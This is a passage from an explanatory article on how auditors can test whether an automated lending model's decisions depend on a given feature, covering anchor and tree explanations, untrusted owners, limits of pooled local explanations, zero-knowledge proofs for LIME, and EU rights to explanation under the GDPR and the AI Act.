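An anchor is a range of values for each feature within which all or most inputs get the same decision as the applicant. How much it helps an auditor depends on where the range lies. Suppose she knows that a lender approves anyone above some income threshold, and an applicant with an income of 70 is approved. She can already infer that higher earners are approved, so an anchor from 70 to 100 adds nothing, but she would learn from an anchor from 55 to 100 that the threshold is no higher than 55.

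In the worst case, every anchor is useless, and the auditor has to learn the weights almost as if she had no explanations. Yadav and colleagues also tried more typical anchors, taking up to 30 points from each as extra examples with known decisions. On the Adult income data set, this gave a more accurate estimate of the weights with less than half as many queries. The experiment measured how fast the auditor learns the model, so the saving for the audit itself is inferred.

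For a decision tree, the explanation is the series of conditions that led to the decision. If the feature appears among them, the auditor stops and reports that the model is sensitive to it. Otherwise, she changes the input so that it fails one of the conditions and follows another branch, then queries the model again. The researchers ran this procedure 1,000 times on each tree. The table shows the smallest and largest trees for each data set.

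| Data set and feature | Nodes | Nodes that use the feature | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, gender | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype, wilderness area | 119 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| Covertype, wilderness area | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit, sex | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit, sex | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

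All of these trees used the feature, so the averages measure how quickly an auditor finds a feature that a tree uses. To establish that a tree never uses a feature, she has to see every path. A binary tree has about half as many paths as nodes, so a tree with 1,158 nodes would take at least 579 queries.

The comparison also favours the path method, which stops as soon as it finds the feature, while random testing has to find two inputs with different decisions. A tree can split on gender and still reach the same decision on both sides, so the auditor still needs a responsive pair to prove that the output depends on gender.

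Yadav and colleagues also describe a general strategy. The auditor keeps a list of all the models that fit the answers so far and picks the query whose least helpful answer would rule out the most models. She stops when the verdict on the feature would be the same for every remaining model. She may never identify the owner's model, but she often learns a good deal about it, and owners may resist this for the same reason they keep the model secret.

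### When the auditor doesn't trust the owner

The explanations an owner supplies can misrepresent the model. The owner may have a motive to mislead, since a refused applicant could use a truthful explanation as evidence of discrimination.

Yadav and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot detect when all the decisions and explanations in an audit come from a different model. They suggest that the owner could hand the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries.

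The auditor can do more if she trusts the decisions but not the explanations. A counterfactual is an input that should get a different decision, and she can check this with one query. If the decision does differ, she has proof of dependence, whatever the owner's motives. The conclusion of independence relied on there being no closer counterfactual, which is much harder to check. She can sample inputs closer to the original and look for one with a different decision, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

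Checking an anchor can take more samples than testing without one. By a standard bound, the auditor needs about 18,400 samples from an anchor to estimate the share of its inputs that get the stated decision to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Without explanations, she needs only 300 random pairs to detect a feature that changes the decision in 1% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without anchors if the owner is likely to lie.

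### Pooling explanations from many people

People affected by a model could also pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check them for consistency. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases such a group would need.

An explanation here consists of a region around a person's data and a simple rule that should match the model within that region. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that it refuses people with an income between 45 and 55 and a debt between 30 and 40. If the lender uses Model C and applicants are spread evenly over incomes from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 40, it approves one-eighth of the people in that region, so the explanation's local loss is 12.5%.

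The auditor sets a limit on local loss, such as 10%, and estimates what share of explanations reach or exceed it. She receives a random sample of cases and can't choose her own. To judge the explanation above, she needs other applicants in the same region. The region contains 2.5% of applicants, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 applicants from it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the locality, which is the share of the population that the smallest region covers. They give a method that succeeds with about that many cases, ignoring logarithmic factors and the required accuracy. They also prove that for any method there is a model and a set of explanations on which a much smaller sample gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. This holds even if the auditor combines weak evidence from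 many regions.

Regions become tiny when there are many features. If the lender's explanation also restricted 18 other independent features to half of their usual range, the region would contain about one applicant in ten million. The auditor would need about 262 million applicants to expect 25 of them to fall in the region.

An explainer could use larger regions, but a simple rule may then no longer fit the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with data on three nested spheres, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. A linear rule can't follow the curve of the spheres over a large region. For any point on the outer sphere, they prove that a linear explanation over a ball either is wrong for at least one-sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 21 features, that upper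 limit on coverage is about one in 3.5 billion.

The spheres are an artificial example. The researchers argue that explanations of image classifiers are just as local, because a map of one photograph gives little information about others, but they didn't measure this. They think anchors for tables with few features can be audited. Their definition doesn't cover SHAP. They conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy, and that only an auditor with more access could.

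This conclusion is convincing for complex models when the auditor can't choose which cases she sees. An auditor who can choose is better off because she can submit as many applications as she likes from one region, though she still has to know which are realistic. The result also concerns whether explanations are accurate, which is a harder question than whether the output depends on an input. A responsive pair answers the easier question without any explanation, but few real applicants form such a pair when there are many features.

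### Commitments and cryptographic proofs

The most direct remedy is to give a trusted auditor the model, so she can compute the explanations herself or use a verifier. But she also has to know that the owner uses the same model for its customers and doesn't replace it after the audit.

To make a cryptographic commitment, the owner publishes a short string computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the owner can't later present different weights that match it. The owner can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that it computed a result from the committed weights, without revealing them.

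Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine the two for LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a linear model to the outputs for nearby inputs. The system works as follows:

1. The owner commits to the weights and to a secret random number. The design of the model is public, and the settings of LIME are either public or also committed.
2. A customer sends her data and a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine which nearby inputs LIME uses, so neither side can choose them.
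3. The owner returns the decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof covers the choice of nearby inputs, the model's output for each of them and the fit of the linear model.
4. The customer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The owner proves that the finished fit is close to the best possible one, which takes less work than finding it. Proving every step of the fit would be slow.

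The researchers tested the system on three standard data sets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features and 300 nearby inputs per explanation. For neural networks, a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to generate on a server with 64 processors. The proof was about 13 kilobytes, and the customer needed at most 0.12 seconds to check it. Rounding the weights to four decimal places, which the proofs require, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

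These proofs are practical for a loan decision, but the models tested were small. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, with fewer than a thousand weights, and the other models were forests of five or six decision trees. The results don't show that such proofs would be practical for a large model.

If an applicant is far from the decision boundary, all 300 nearby inputs get the same decision and LIME's explanation is empty, even though larger changes would alter the decision. A customer could mistake this for a constant output. Yadav and colleagues therefore include a variant, BorderLIME, that moves away from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the model at the closest such point. The table compares the resources needed for neural networks.

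| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 kB | 18.3 kB |

A valid proof shows that the owner ran the agreed method on the committed model, but not that the method describes that model accurately. LIME, like other attribution methods, can miss dependence. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the system offers no protection if the committed model is corrupt, and that guarding against this would require a proof of how the owner trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes proofs of training for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They show that the model came from running the stated training procedure on a committed data set, without revealing the data or the model.

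To check only whether a model's output depends on its input, an auditor can ask for proofs of the two decisions in a responsive pair instead of a proof of an explanation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) develops a way to prove that an output came from a committed model using less computation. Its guarantees against an owner who substitutes another model are narrower than those of a full zero-knowledge proof because they hold only for specified distributions of models and queries.

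Showing that a model's output doesn't depend on its input would require a proof about a whole range of inputs. According to Yadav and colleagues, the owner of a neural network can prove in zero knowledge how far an input can move in any direction before the decision changes. This would guarantee to an outsider without access to the weights that the output is constant within that distance.

### What the law requires

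In the European Union, a person who wants to know what an automated decision depended on can rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in the case of the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22, summarises the Court's ruling that a company that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led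 to a different result.

That remark describes a replacement test for one person. If Model B refused a southern applicant, she would learn from a truthful answer that a northern postcode would have led to approval, but no change in her income would have. If no change in any of her data could have led to approval, she would learn that the result was fixed in advance.

The remark supports only a limited test of input dependence. The Court says only that such information "could" be appropriate, so a company may be able to explain its decision in another way. The company also runs the test itself and chooses which variations to report, and the ruling gives the person no right to submit altered applications and see the results.

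A court or data protection authority may be able to check more. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot have a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. The ruling leaves the Austrian dispute to the Austrian court. After the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the right to information on credit scoring.

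The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on a covered system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere, so it supplements the GDPR.

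On paper, this right, set out in Article 86, appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended list of exceptions, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, doesn't mention Article 86 either.

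A refused applicant probably can't enforce it yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 111, as amended, also exempts most systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. If those rules start to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, the exemption would cover every credit-scoring system in use in December 2026. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

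Article 86 is also a weaker test of input dependence than the Court's remark. It doesn't mention changes to the person's data, and a lender might satisfy it by stating that a low credit score was the main reason for a refusal. An account of the system's role should at least show whether the lender's decision depended on the score, but it need not explain what the score depended on, which a lender that buys its scores from another company may not know.
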